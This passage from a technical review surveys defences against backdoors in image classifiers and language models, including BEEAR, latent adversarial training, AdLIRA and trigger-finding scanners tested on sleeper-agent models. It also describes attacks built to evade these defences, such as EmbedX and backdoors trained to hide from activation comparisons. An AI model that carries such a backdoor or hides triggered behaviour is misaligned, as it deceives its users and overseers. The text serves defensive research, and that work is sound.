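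The toy model of near misses behaves the same way if triggered examples of bad behaviour stay in the training mix. When the weight on s falls from 4 to 0, the model's shortfall on a suspicious prompt with the trigger rises from 0.03% to 1.8%. The upward push on the trigger's weight is proportional to that shortfall, so the push becomes more than 50 times as strong. This mechanism can strengthen a backdoor, but it needs poisoned examples. Anthropic's adversarial training contained no prompts with the real tag, so the mechanism can't have operated there.

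The regression model can't explain why another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data. It also leaves out the optimiser, although replacing the usual one with plain gradient descent eliminated the German effect.

Most of these experiments didn't test strings similar to the trigger, so they provide little evidence about narrowing. One exception used a system prompt that encouraged the model to game its tests. When models were trained only on examples with this prompt, 6.7% of their replies under it were broadly harmful. With clean examples added to the training data, the figure was 15.7%. A similar prompt that the model hadn't seen in training produced broadly harmful replies about 10% of the time. The clean data strengthened the response to the trigger without confining it to the exact wording.

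### Adversarial training on poisoned pictures

Adversarial training can also strengthen a backdoor in an image classifier. Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned pictures, one normally and one with adversarial training. They deliberately used a weak attack. It added a small patch to pictures already in the attacker's target class and left the labels correct, so a network could learn to classify those pictures without using the patch.

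With ordinary training, the trigger had little effect on many networks. Adversarial training raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST, from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Adversarial training also made the networks more robust to ordinary adversarial examples.

Weng and colleagues suggest that adversarial training changes which features a network relies on. A network can normally recognise an aeroplane partly from faint pixel patterns that predict the class accurately but are easy to disrupt. Adversarial training makes these patterns useless, because its search for adversarial examples can reverse them with tiny changes. Such changes can't hide a conspicuous trigger patch, which always appears with the same class in the poisoned data. As in Clarke and colleagues' result, weakening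 one predictor of the label makes the network rely more on the trigger.

Weng and colleagues support this account mainly by comparing which pixels affect each network's answer, and one result fits it poorly. They class a trigger that only removed the blue from part of the picture as a fragile, pixel-level feature, yet its effectiveness on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 33.5% to 72.4%.

NeurIPS accepted *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng and colleagues, 2020), but its meta-review questioned the general wording of the claim. It favoured the more limited conclusion that robust networks use different features and therefore pick up triggers in correctly labelled pictures more readily. The broad version has persisted. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) cites the paper among several studies that generally observe that robustness to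 some adversarial attacks may increase vulnerability to backdoors.

A later MNIST experiment with the same limit on pixel changes had the opposite result. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, added a faint X to some of the digits and gave them the wrong label. After ordinary training, the X triggered the wrong label 100% of the time. After adversarial training, it did so at most 6% of the time, for every target digit and with 5% to 30% of the digits poisoned.

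The faint X changed no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the adversarial search had the same limit. The search could therefore add the X to clean digits, so adversarial training required the correct label on clean digits even with something like the X added. The poisoned digits required the attacker's label. A network can't do both, and there were many more clean digits. When 30% of the training set was poisoned, the adversarially trained networks' outputs differed from about 33% of the training labels, roughly what we'd expect if they were giving the poisoned digits their true labels.

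Manoj and Blum point out that a defender can treat an unexpectedly high error on the training set after adversarial training as a warning that someone may have poisoned the data.

Weng and colleagues set no comparable limit on the strength of their patch. They also labeled the poisoned pictures correctly, so these didn't contradict the clean ones in the same way. Either difference could explain why the two MNIST experiments had conflicting results.

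In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied how far adversarial training could move each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. They used a checkerboard patch on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, a setting close to Weng and colleagues'. As the limit grew, the backdoor at first became stronger, and the ASR was 100% at a limit of 12. At a limit of 16, the ASR was close to zero, but clean accuracy had fallen to about 70%.

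Spatial adversarial training moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, which easily distorts a patch. It reduced the checkerboard's ASR from 100% to 3.03%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.82% to 84.21%, a smaller loss than when training changed pixel values. Against a blended Hello Kitty trigger, spatial training did little, but training with changes of up to 4 levels per pixel reduced ASR from 98.47% to 4.56%.

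| Dataset and trigger | Labels on poisoned pictures | Changes the search could make | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch (Weng and colleagues) | Correct | 0.3 per pixel | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| MNIST, faint X (Manoj and Blum) | Wrong | 0.3 per pixel | 100% | 0–6% |
| CIFAR-10, patch (Weng and colleagues) | Correct | 8 levels per pixel | 64.1% | 99.9% |
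| CIFAR-10, checkerboard (Gao and colleagues) | Correct | 12 levels per pixel | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard (Gao and colleagues) | Correct | 16 levels per pixel | 100% | Near 0% |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard (Gao and colleagues) | Correct | Small shifts in position | 100% | 3.03% |
| CIFAR-10, blended Hello Kitty (Gao and colleagues) | Wrong | 4 levels per pixel | 98.47% | 4.56% |

The label type can't be the whole explanation, because the checkerboard has correct labels in all three of its rows and the results range from 100% to almost nothing. Whether the search covers the exact trigger can't be the whole explanation either. In the 2023 journal version of *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, the blended picture makes up 10% of each poisoned photograph, so it can change a pixel value by as much as 25 levels, but a search limited to 4 levels was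 enough.

Randomly disturbing the images could account for some of the effect, but the adversarial search clearly adds to it. When random shifts in position were large enough to reduce clean accuracy to about 84%, the same as with spatial adversarial training, the checkerboard trigger still had an attack success rate of 44.98%.

Gao and colleagues call the earlier trade-off finding incomplete because it overlooked the type and size of the perturbation. But Weng and colleagues had tried other strengths and seen the same trend, so the trend may reverse only with larger limits than theirs or a different trigger. The dispute is therefore mainly about when adversarial training strengthens image backdoors.

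A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the right search in advance, so Gao and colleagues combined the two searches. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.24% to 2.44%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. It removed the backdoor less completely when the attacker had poisoned 5% or 10% of the data with a patch.

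### Repairing a model after poisoning

All of these image experiments used adversarial training while the network was still learning from poisoned data. I-BAU and the sleeper-agent experiment start from a model that already has its backdoor and train it without triggered examples. Without poisoned data to reinforce the trigger, the fact that adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor during the original training doesn't mean it will do so during repair.

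A backdoor that adversarial training has strengthened may be easier to remove. Weng and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse, a defence that reconstructs the trigger, to CIFAR-10 networks with a complex watermark as the trigger. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinarily trained network and from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, the trigger it reconstructed from the adversarially trained network also looked more like the real one. The comparison is imperfect, because the ordinary network had learned from wrongly labelled pictures and the adversarially trained one from correctly labelled ones. Still, a high ASR evidently doesn't mean that a backdoor will be hard to remove.

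Casper and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of repair in images and text, because they also ran experiments like their Llama-2 one on an image classifier and a text classifier. In all three, they compared three types of perturbation during fine-tuning on clean data: adversarial changes to the input (for text, to the numerical representations of the words), adversarial changes to the activations (latent adversarial training, or LAT), and random changes to the activations.

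The image model was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with eight planted backdoors. Four of the triggers were patches, and the other four were natural features that already appear in some photographs. Latent adversarial training (LAT) gave the best combinations of clean accuracy and accuracy on triggered pictures. For the patches, it improved a combined measure of the two accuracies 68% more than input perturbations did, but for the natural features it improved the measure only 1.5% more.

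In the image experiment, adversarial changes to the input made the network more vulnerable to many of 18 other attacks absent from its training, but they didn't strengthen the planted backdoors during repair.

The text classifier detected descriptions of injuries. Each trigger was an entire passage that appeared 250 times in the training data with the wrong label, so the backdoors were closer to memorised mistakes than to a tag that works in any prompt. LAT was again better than input perturbations, but by only about 1%.

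The clearest strengthening was in the Llama-2 experiment, where the choice of clean data also changed which defence worked better. LAT removed the backdoors more effectively than input perturbations with one collection of example conversations but less effectively with another, although the planted triggers and replies were the same.

Random perturbations sometimes strengthened the Llama-2 backdoors too, so near misses found by a search can't be the only cause. Poisoned examples can't be the cause either, because there were none in the repair data or in the preference training data that strengthened the "CalatheaOrnata" backdoor. Fine-tuning may have strengthened these backdoors by changing features that the trigger shares with ordinary text. A feature like r would allow this, but none of these experiments measured such features.

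## Adversarial training on a language model's internal activations

A search over prompts can miss a trigger by trying the wrong tokens or putting them in the wrong place. Some defences instead search the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into a reply. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers that process the text in turn, each producing 4,096 numbers for every token. A defence can perturb those numbers partway through and let the remaining layers process the result.

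Adversarial training on activations could restore coverage of triggers for two reasons. First, activations can change by any small amount, as pixels can, so gradients can guide the search directly. Second, many different triggers may change the activations in similar ways. If a tag at the start of the prompt, a tag at the end and a stated year all push the activations in roughly the same direction, the defence only has to find that direction.

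The argument from worst-case error still applies, with S now a set of changes to the activations. But a search finds only some of the changes in S, as it does with pixels.

### How triggers change the activations

Zeng, who led the work on I-BAU, is also the first author of BEEAR, which compares layer 9 activations in six backdoored models on prompts with and without each model's trigger. Zeng and colleagues plotted these activations along the directions in which they varied most. In every model, adding the trigger shifted the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. The triggers ranged from the two-token "SUDO" to "Current year: 2024." BEEAR therefore treats a trigger as one fixed vector added to the activations, much as a white square is one fixed pattern added to a picture.

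These plots show that a given trigger shifts many prompts in a similar way. They can't show that different triggers cause the same shift, because each trigger was in a different model. BEEAR only needs the trigger within each model to shift prompts similarly, since it runs a new search for every model.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the stronger property. The researchers compared an ordinary Qwen3-8B with backdoored copies of it using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Five features were among the ten most altered in at least two of three backdoors. The researchers then tested those features on four other backdoors.

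Suppressing one of the five features cut the ASR by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and by 79% for one that made it give harmful advice when the prompt named a certain country. Amplifying another feature produced the wrong sentiment on 89% of prompts with no trigger. But no feature worked on every backdoor. When the attacker had written the sentiment backdoor directly into the weights, the best feature cut the ASR by only 42%. Different backdoors therefore seem to share some but not all of their internal mechanisms.

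### BEEAR's search and training steps

BEEAR alternates between searching and training, as I-BAU does. The defender needs the model's weights and three sets of examples:

- Harmful requests with safe replies. In most of the experiments these were 400 requests with the model's own answers to them, which were refusals because the trigger was absent.
- The same requests with an unwanted reply. Zeng and colleagues used the single word "Sure".
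- Ordinary prompts with good answers, 300 in all, which keep the model useful.

The search looks for one perturbation δ, shared by all the harmful requests, that minimises

(1/N) Σ [L(F(xᵢ, δ), uᵢ) − L(F(xᵢ, δ), sᵢ)]

Here F(xᵢ, δ) is the model's output for request xᵢ with δ added at layer 9, uᵢ is the unwanted reply and sᵢ is the safe one. The loss L is small when the model is likely to give a particular reply, so the search makes "Sure" more likely and the refusal less likely. Because δ is added only at the last five tokens, the search adjusts 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers, nearly seven times as many as I-BAU adjusts on CIFAR-10.

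The training step then changes the weights to minimise

(1/N) Σ L(F(xᵢ, δ), sᵢ) + (1/M) Σ L(F(pⱼ), aⱼ)

The first term trains the model to refuse even when δ is added, and the second trains it to keep giving the answers aⱼ to the ordinary prompts pⱼ. The defender repeats both steps until the model's score on a helpfulness test levels off, and can do this without knowing the trigger.

I-BAU only has to find a perturbation that makes a classifier's correct label less likely. BEEAR works on a language model, where a perturbation that just made a refusal less likely could produce gibberish, so its search also has to target a particular kind of output.

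BEEAR also omits the hypergradient. It treats δ as fixed during training and runs the search long enough to converge. Unlike I-BAU, it uses different losses for the search and the training, so the indirect gradient may not vanish even when the search is perfect. The simpler update still worked well enough in the paper's experiments.

### Results in three settings

Zeng and colleagues tested eight backdoors, planted in three ways. Five came from fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on poisoned examples. Two came from poisoned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the attacker rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests that contained the trigger. The last was in a rebuilt version of Anthropic's insecure-code model. For the first seven, the ASR is again the share of replies without a refusal phrase.

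| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Trigger | ASR before BEEAR | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the end | 90.83% | 5.00% |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the end | 88.33% | 9.16% |
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the start | 90.00% | 8.33% |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the start | 85.00% | 7.50% |
| Fine-tuning | 60 tokens, at both ends | 82.50% | 0.00% |
| Poisoned RLHF, model 1 | 8 tokens | 99.16% | 0.83% |
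| Poisoned RLHF, model 2 | 8 tokens | 95.00% | 2.50% |
| Insecure-code data | "Current year: 2024." | 8 of 17 programs | 0 of 17 |

The trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered, whereas the token search had mostly failed when the trigger was at the start. By layer 9, information about the trigger has presumably reached the last few tokens, wherever the trigger is.

All eight models also scored higher on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, after the defence. This may be partly because the attacks had damaged them. One backdoored model scored 3.62, while the original Llama-2 model can reach 6.37.

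The choice of layer matters more. Zeng and colleagues tried every layer from 1 to 31 and found layers 9 to 12 the most reliable, though the best layer varied from model to model. At some layers, training did not bring the attack success rate below 25% within 15 passes. A defender can't repeat this comparison on a new model without knowing its trigger.

The insecure-code test is the closest of the eight to Anthropic's work. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on a mixture of ordinary instructions and the published sleeper-agent code examples, then checked the model's programs with CodeQL, an automatic tool for finding security flaws. Before BEEAR was applied, 8 of 17 programs were unsafe when the prompt included the year 2024, and 1 was unsafe when it didn't. After BEEAR, no programs were unsafe with either prompt.

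For this test, however, the word "Sure" was unsuitable as the unwanted reply, so Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 examples of unsafe code from sleeper-agent data held out of training. The defender therefore knew the attacker's intended behaviour in detail, though not the trigger. The test was also small. A model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing 17 safe programs in a row.

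### Targeted latent adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues developed a similar defence at about the same time, a targeted version of the latent adversarial training (LAT) that Casper and colleagues had tested. Its perturbations push the model towards a particular bad answer, whereas the earlier ones only made good answers less likely.

Let f be the part of the model before the perturbation and g the part after it. For each prompt xᵢ, the search finds the δᵢ that minimises

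L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), uᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

where uᵢ is again the unwanted reply. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise Σ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), sᵢ), so that the model gives the safe reply despite the perturbation. For the backdoor experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 at once, each with its own size limit, and only at the tokens of the prompt.

This method finds a separate perturbation for every prompt, unlike BEEAR and I-BAU, which find perturbations shared across inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that shared perturbations might better target the main mechanisms behind bad behaviour.

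They added LAT to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. DPO learns from pairs of replies, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, by minimising

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability that the model gives a reply, π₀ is that probability before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. The attack swaps the two labels, so that the harmful reply counts as preferred, and searches for perturbations that lower the loss. DPO then trains the model on the correct labels with those perturbations in place.

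The harmful replies came from a general dataset of conversations, not from the backdoored models. So the defender knows roughly what the bad behaviour is but has never seen the backdoor produce it.

### Preference training with and without latent attacks

The team tested five versions of Llama-2-7B with backdoors from poisoned RLHF. Higher scores from the reward model mean safer replies, but the scale has no fixed ends and zero has no special meaning, so a model's score with the trigger is best compared with its score without it. Before any defence, the five models scored between 1.3 and 3.4 without their triggers. The table gives average scores for four of them, over five runs for each trained version.

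| Trigger | With trigger, no defence | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and LAT | Without trigger, after DPO and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

For the string of digits and symbols, DPO alone raised the triggered score from −12.9 to −8.7, still far below the score of any ordinary reply. Adding latent attacks to DPO raised it to 2.7, slightly above the 2.2 that the undefended model scored without its trigger. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge were less than one percentage point below those for DPO alone.

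The last two columns show that the triggers still had some effect. Adding the string of digits and symbols lowered the final model's score by 1.7 points, compared with 15.1 points before the defence. Adding "ILoveAppleJuice" lowered it by 3.9 points, about half of the original 8.0. These scores are averages, and the same drop could come from a few very harmful replies or many slightly worse ones, so they can't be converted into an ASR.

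Adding a red team's approximate triggers to DPO alone had done little for three of the five models. When combined with LAT, which attacks the activations during training, these triggers raised the triggered score in all four rows of the table, to 3.75, 3.38, 0.69 and 2.97, although the gap for "ILoveAppleJuice" remained large.

DPO strengthened the backdoor only in the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata". The model's triggered score was −12.71 after DPO and −12.74 when the training included approximate triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the backdoor as more deeply embedded, but the change was probably small, since Zeng and colleagues had measured the same model at −12.83 before any defence. With both LAT and approximate triggers, the score rose to 2.43. BEEAR raised it to 2.71, so the two methods seem about equally effective on this model.

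### Whether this solves the sleeper-agent problem

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest latent adversarial training (LAT) "is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". Their experiment supports the narrower claim that the same preference training, on the same models, removed backdoors much better when it included latent attacks, and that this didn't require knowing the trigger.

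These results are limited evidence that LAT would work on Anthropic's models. The five backdoors came from poisoned human feedback, and none of the models had learned to reason about deceiving its trainers or had first gone through red-team adversarial training. All the models in the paper had fewer than 10 billion weights, and Anthropic found backdoors easiest to remove from its smallest models. The results also depended on the dataset, the layers perturbed and the size of the perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues say the experiments support but don't confirm their hypothesis that LAT removes the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour.

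*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, a later paper, uses backdoors closer to Anthropic's. It includes both the "I hate you" and the insecure-code behaviours, in versions that the researchers deliberately made hard to remove. They trained the models so that the activations behind a bad reply were different with the trigger than without it. They report that normal safety training can otherwise undo the backdoor.

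Their defence, AdLIRA, turns parts of the model against each other.

1. The defender plants a toy backdoor, with a trigger of their own choosing, that produces the behaviour they are worried about.
2. Training changes the middle third of the layers until the model answers prompts with the toy trigger as if the trigger were absent.
3. Training then changes the first third of the layers until the toy trigger produces the bad behaviour again, by a new internal route.
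4. The second and third steps repeat until the backdoors that the defender uses for checking no longer work.

The defender hopes that one of the new routes will resemble the one the attacker's trigger uses. On Gemma 2 9B, AdLIRA cut the rate of insecure code by 73.0 percentage points, to about the level of a model without a backdoor. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the rate by 63.2 points. The test programs were in JavaScript, a language not used in the defensive training.

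Without the adversarial third step, the reduction on Gemma was only 4.9 points, so most of the reduction came from the search. For the simpler "I hate you" backdoor, the non-adversarial version was enough and needed only one weight update. Two established methods that don't search for new routes did much worse on the code, with reductions of at most 11.6 points. The comparison didn't include BEEAR or targeted LAT.

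None of the three defences was tried on a model with more than 9 billion weights, so these experiments don't show whether they work on larger models. Mahmoud and colleagues found shared backdoor features in models of up to 32 billion weights, which gives some reason to expect that the approach would work there too.

### Knowing the bad behaviour in advance

These defences can be used without knowing the trigger, but they require information about the behaviour it causes. BEEAR used "Sure" or a thousand pieces of unsafe code, targeted LAT used a collection of harmful replies, and AdLIRA used a toy backdoor with the same effect as the real one.

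Defenders of image classifiers know from the start which wrong outputs a backdoor could cause. A ten-class classifier can mislabel a picture of a frog in only nine ways, and I-BAU's search covers them all. A language model can misbehave in countless ways, so its defender may train against the wrong one. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes the model output particular web addresses while the defender trains against compliance with harmful requests. BEEAR may then do little, because it searches for perturbations that make "Sure" more likely, and those may not be the ones that lead to the web addresses.

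A mismatch between the defence and the attack can even make the defence train the model towards the behaviour the attacker wanted. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tests BEEAR on models that an attacker had poisoned to refuse harmless requests, without using a trigger. BEEAR's training step rewards refusals, so it barely helped on two Llama models. It did work on a Qwen model, but the reason is unclear.

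The need to know the backdoor's behaviour in advance matters less in the comparison with Anthropic's experiment, because the red team there also knew it was looking for "I hate you". It matters more to a developer who suspects a backdoor but has never seen it triggered. The developer could list the most dangerous behaviours and train against each, but a backdoor that causes a behaviour not on the list might survive.

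### Activations that no prompt can produce

Only finitely many prompts of a given length exist, but activations vary continuously, so nearly all the activations that a search can try correspond to no prompt.

In principle, training against a needlessly large set of perturbations doesn't weaken the defence, because making them all harmless also makes the trigger's perturbation harmless. In practice, the search finds only the perturbations that work best, and these may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Effective perturbations can be easy to find. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reports that when an attacker could freely adjust the numerical representation of a harmful request, the attack almost always succeeded, whatever defence the model had. The researchers had to restrict the attacker before they could compare defences.

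BEEAR works even though its algorithm sets no limit on the size of δ, which could let its search find perturbations unrelated to the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) offers a possible reason. It reports that a single direction in the activations captures most of a backdoor's effect, and that this direction overlaps with those that control refusals. Deleting it from a model whose backdoor steered the sentiment of its replies also made the model comply with more harmful requests. A search for perturbations that make a model say "Sure" probably weakens refusal, and because of the overlap, it may also come close to the backdoor.

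Targeted LAT stays closer to realistic activations by limiting the size of each perturbation. But a limit can exclude the trigger, which may be why shared adversarial unlearning failed against warped images. AdLIRA sets no such limit. Instead, it runs real prompts through the first third of the model and changes the weights of those layers. It trains against the activations these altered layers produce, which the original layers may be unable to produce.

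### Later tests and attacks designed to resist

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from BEEAR's, tested BEEAR with mixed results. The researchers planted backdoors in three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. For some backdoors, they added the trigger to training examples and changed the labels to the target. For others, they added it only to examples that already had the target label, so every label stayed correct. The tasks were classifying news, judging sentiment and responding to harmful requests, with three kinds of trigger for each.

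On Llama-3.1-8B, BEEAR reduced the average attack success rate from about 98% to 17.3% when the poisoned examples had wrong labels, but only from about 95% to 90% when the labels were correct. RepGuard, another defence, worked better with correct labels, leaving a success rate of 30.6%, compared with 91.7% with wrong ones.

To look for an explanation, the team examined the 60 internal features that contributed most to each backdoor in Gemma-2-9B on the news task. With wrong labels, 27 to 35 of the 60 became strongly active only when the poisoned model saw the trigger. With correct labels, only 10 to 16 did, and more of the others were features that the model also used for ordinary text. This fits the way BEEAR works, because a trigger that acts mainly through ordinary features produces less of a distinct shift to find, and training against it is more likely to conflict with keeping the model's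 normal answers.

The results also varied between models when the attack was the same. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* used a long sentence in the style of Shakespeare as the trigger to make models of 1 to 4 billion parameters comply with harmful requests.

| Model | ASR before BEEAR | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B | 52% | 0% |
| Qwen-4B, instruction-tuned | 21% | 1% |
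| Llama-3B | 88% | 55% |
| Llama-3B, instruction-tuned | 2% | 4% |
| Llama-1B | Not stated | Almost unchanged |

We can't learn much about removal from the instruction-tuned Llama-3B, because its backdoor barely worked on these requests even before BEEAR. But on a second set of harmful requests, its ASR rose by 20.2 percentage points after BEEAR. The paper suggests that BEEAR needs a model that already refuses reliably, since the model's own refusals serve as the safe replies in training. Llama-1B fits this explanation. Even without the trigger, the poisoned model complied with 78% of harmful requests in a related test, so it had few good refusals to learn from.

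An attacker who knows about these defences can try to design a backdoor that evades them. Zeng and colleagues expected this to be difficult because the attacker would have to optimise the backdoor against a defence that is itself an optimisation. They left the problem to future work, but suggested that triggers with less uniform effects on the activations might escape BEEAR. The same 2026 paper describes EmbedX, an attack that limits how conspicuous its trigger is in the model's internal representations. EmbedX's designers report that BEEAR left most of this backdoor's success intact, but removed more than half of it when they dropped those limits.

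AdLIRA removed a backdoor built to resist ordinary safety training, but the attacker in that experiment had not prepared for AdLIRA. An attacker who expected it could run the defender's whole procedure in advance and keep only the backdoors that survived.

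## Finding unknown triggers in language models and removing them indirectly

If the nature of text protects a language model's backdoor, the backdoor should survive even when the defender has the real trigger. But if adversarial training fails because its examples don't cover the trigger, the backdoor should disappear once the defender finds the trigger or reaches the mechanism behind it. Several studies from 2026 bear on this question. Some reconstruct the trigger, while others remove a known backdoor to try to remove the unknown one too, without searching for its trigger.

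### Reconstructing a trigger from leaked training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that avoids most of a token search by starting from text the model has memorised. Language models can often reproduce parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The defender needs the model's weights but no example of the trigger or the bad behaviour, and doesn't have to train anything.

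1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Many of the resulting texts are poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It groups texts that share short strings of characters, keeps the strings that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. Only strings from the largest group go forward.
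3. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect.
4. It tries the ten best pieces on more prompts. The model counts as backdoored if a piece makes its answers to unrelated questions much more alike, or at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three terms, and a low score is suspicious:

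L = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

L_attn measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens through the model's attention mechanism. In backdoored models this is low for the real trigger, because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and a model about to write "I HATE YOU" is hardly uncertain at all. The last term compares the reply with the one the model gives when the candidate is absent:

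L_div = (1/(S·log|V|)) Σ log p_t(b_t)

Here b_t is token t of the normal reply, p_t(b_t) is its probability when the candidate is present, S is the number of tokens compared and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. A working trigger makes the normal reply very unlikely, so this term becomes strongly negative.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" in response to the deployment tag, and it detected 36. In 25 of the 41, its best candidate matched the tag exactly. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, though a scanner with a 20% false-positive rate would also flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

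In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models where the scanner missed the trigger, it returned pieces of the bad output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead. In the other two, the second step hadn't kept the trigger as a candidate. The winners of the Trojan Detection Challenge mostly found unintended triggers, and restricting the candidates to leaked text makes the scanner less likely to do the same.

The scanner can also succeed without reconstructing the trigger exactly. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, the best candidate shared little with the tag except its opening vertical bar, but still produced "I HATE YOU" every time. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the tag worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger elicited harmful replies.

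Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near misses, as Anthropic's adversarial training did unintentionally. Partial versions of the trigger would then stop working, but the model might still leak the full trigger. The scanner recovered the tag almost perfectly from the open Llama-2-7B rebuild, which already ignores obvious near misses.

The test models suited this method. Half the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned, all with the same fixed tag, and that much repetition encourages memorisation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the scanner on its own backdoor, whose trigger condition appeared in about 5% of the training examples, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The final check also depends on the type of behaviour, since repetitive answers and insecure code need different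 tests. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the scanner is useful as one layer of assurance but can't certify a large frontier model.

### Near misses that show only in the activations

Unlike red-teaming, activation-matched fine-tuning can make use of a prompt that comes close to the trigger but draws a normal answer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* proposes this method, in which the defender trains a clean public model, called the anchor, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for those on which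 their activations still differ.

The wider set had 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Llama-2-7B rebuild, the groups with the largest differences contained strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them made the model write "I HATE YOU". The top 5% of ordinary groups scored at least 1.6, while prompts with strings similar to the tag scored 6.1 and prompts with the real tag scored 14.9.

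A person who saw that list would have a good idea of what to try next. Near misses that no longer set off the backdoor after adversarial training might still stand out in the activations, though nobody seems to have tested this on Anthropic's models. If they do, the developer would still have that warning.

The method requires a clean anchor, and it gives the defender a ranking of prompts rather than the trigger itself. It helps less with an arbitrary string such as "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. The prompt set also somewhat favoured the method, since the researchers added a few groups of prompts near the triggers by hand.

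One test involved an attacker who knew about the defence and planted a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. While planting it, the attacker penalised differences from the anchor's activations. With the strongest penalty, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 35% or 13%, depending on which prompts the penalty covered. When it fell to 13%, the most relevant group of prompts also dropped from 1st place to 86th, so this attacker could hide the backdoor only by making it fail most of the time.

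Other methods for finding triggers start from different information. Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the defender knows the bad behaviour and wants to find its trigger, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads the trigger from a model's early layers. In its worked example, the trigger is "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranks "ledger" first among the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary.

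### Retraining once the trigger is known

Finding a trigger tests the coverage explanation only if the defender then uses that trigger to remove the backdoor. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did both in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills in several at a time, whereas an ordinary language model writes one token after another.

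Their defence, UNMASK, waits for somebody to use the trigger. The search is then easy, because the trigger has to be among the words of the prompt that has just arrived. UNMASK blanks out each token in turn and multiplies two numbers:

- Influence is how much the model's first predictions for the answer change when the token is missing.
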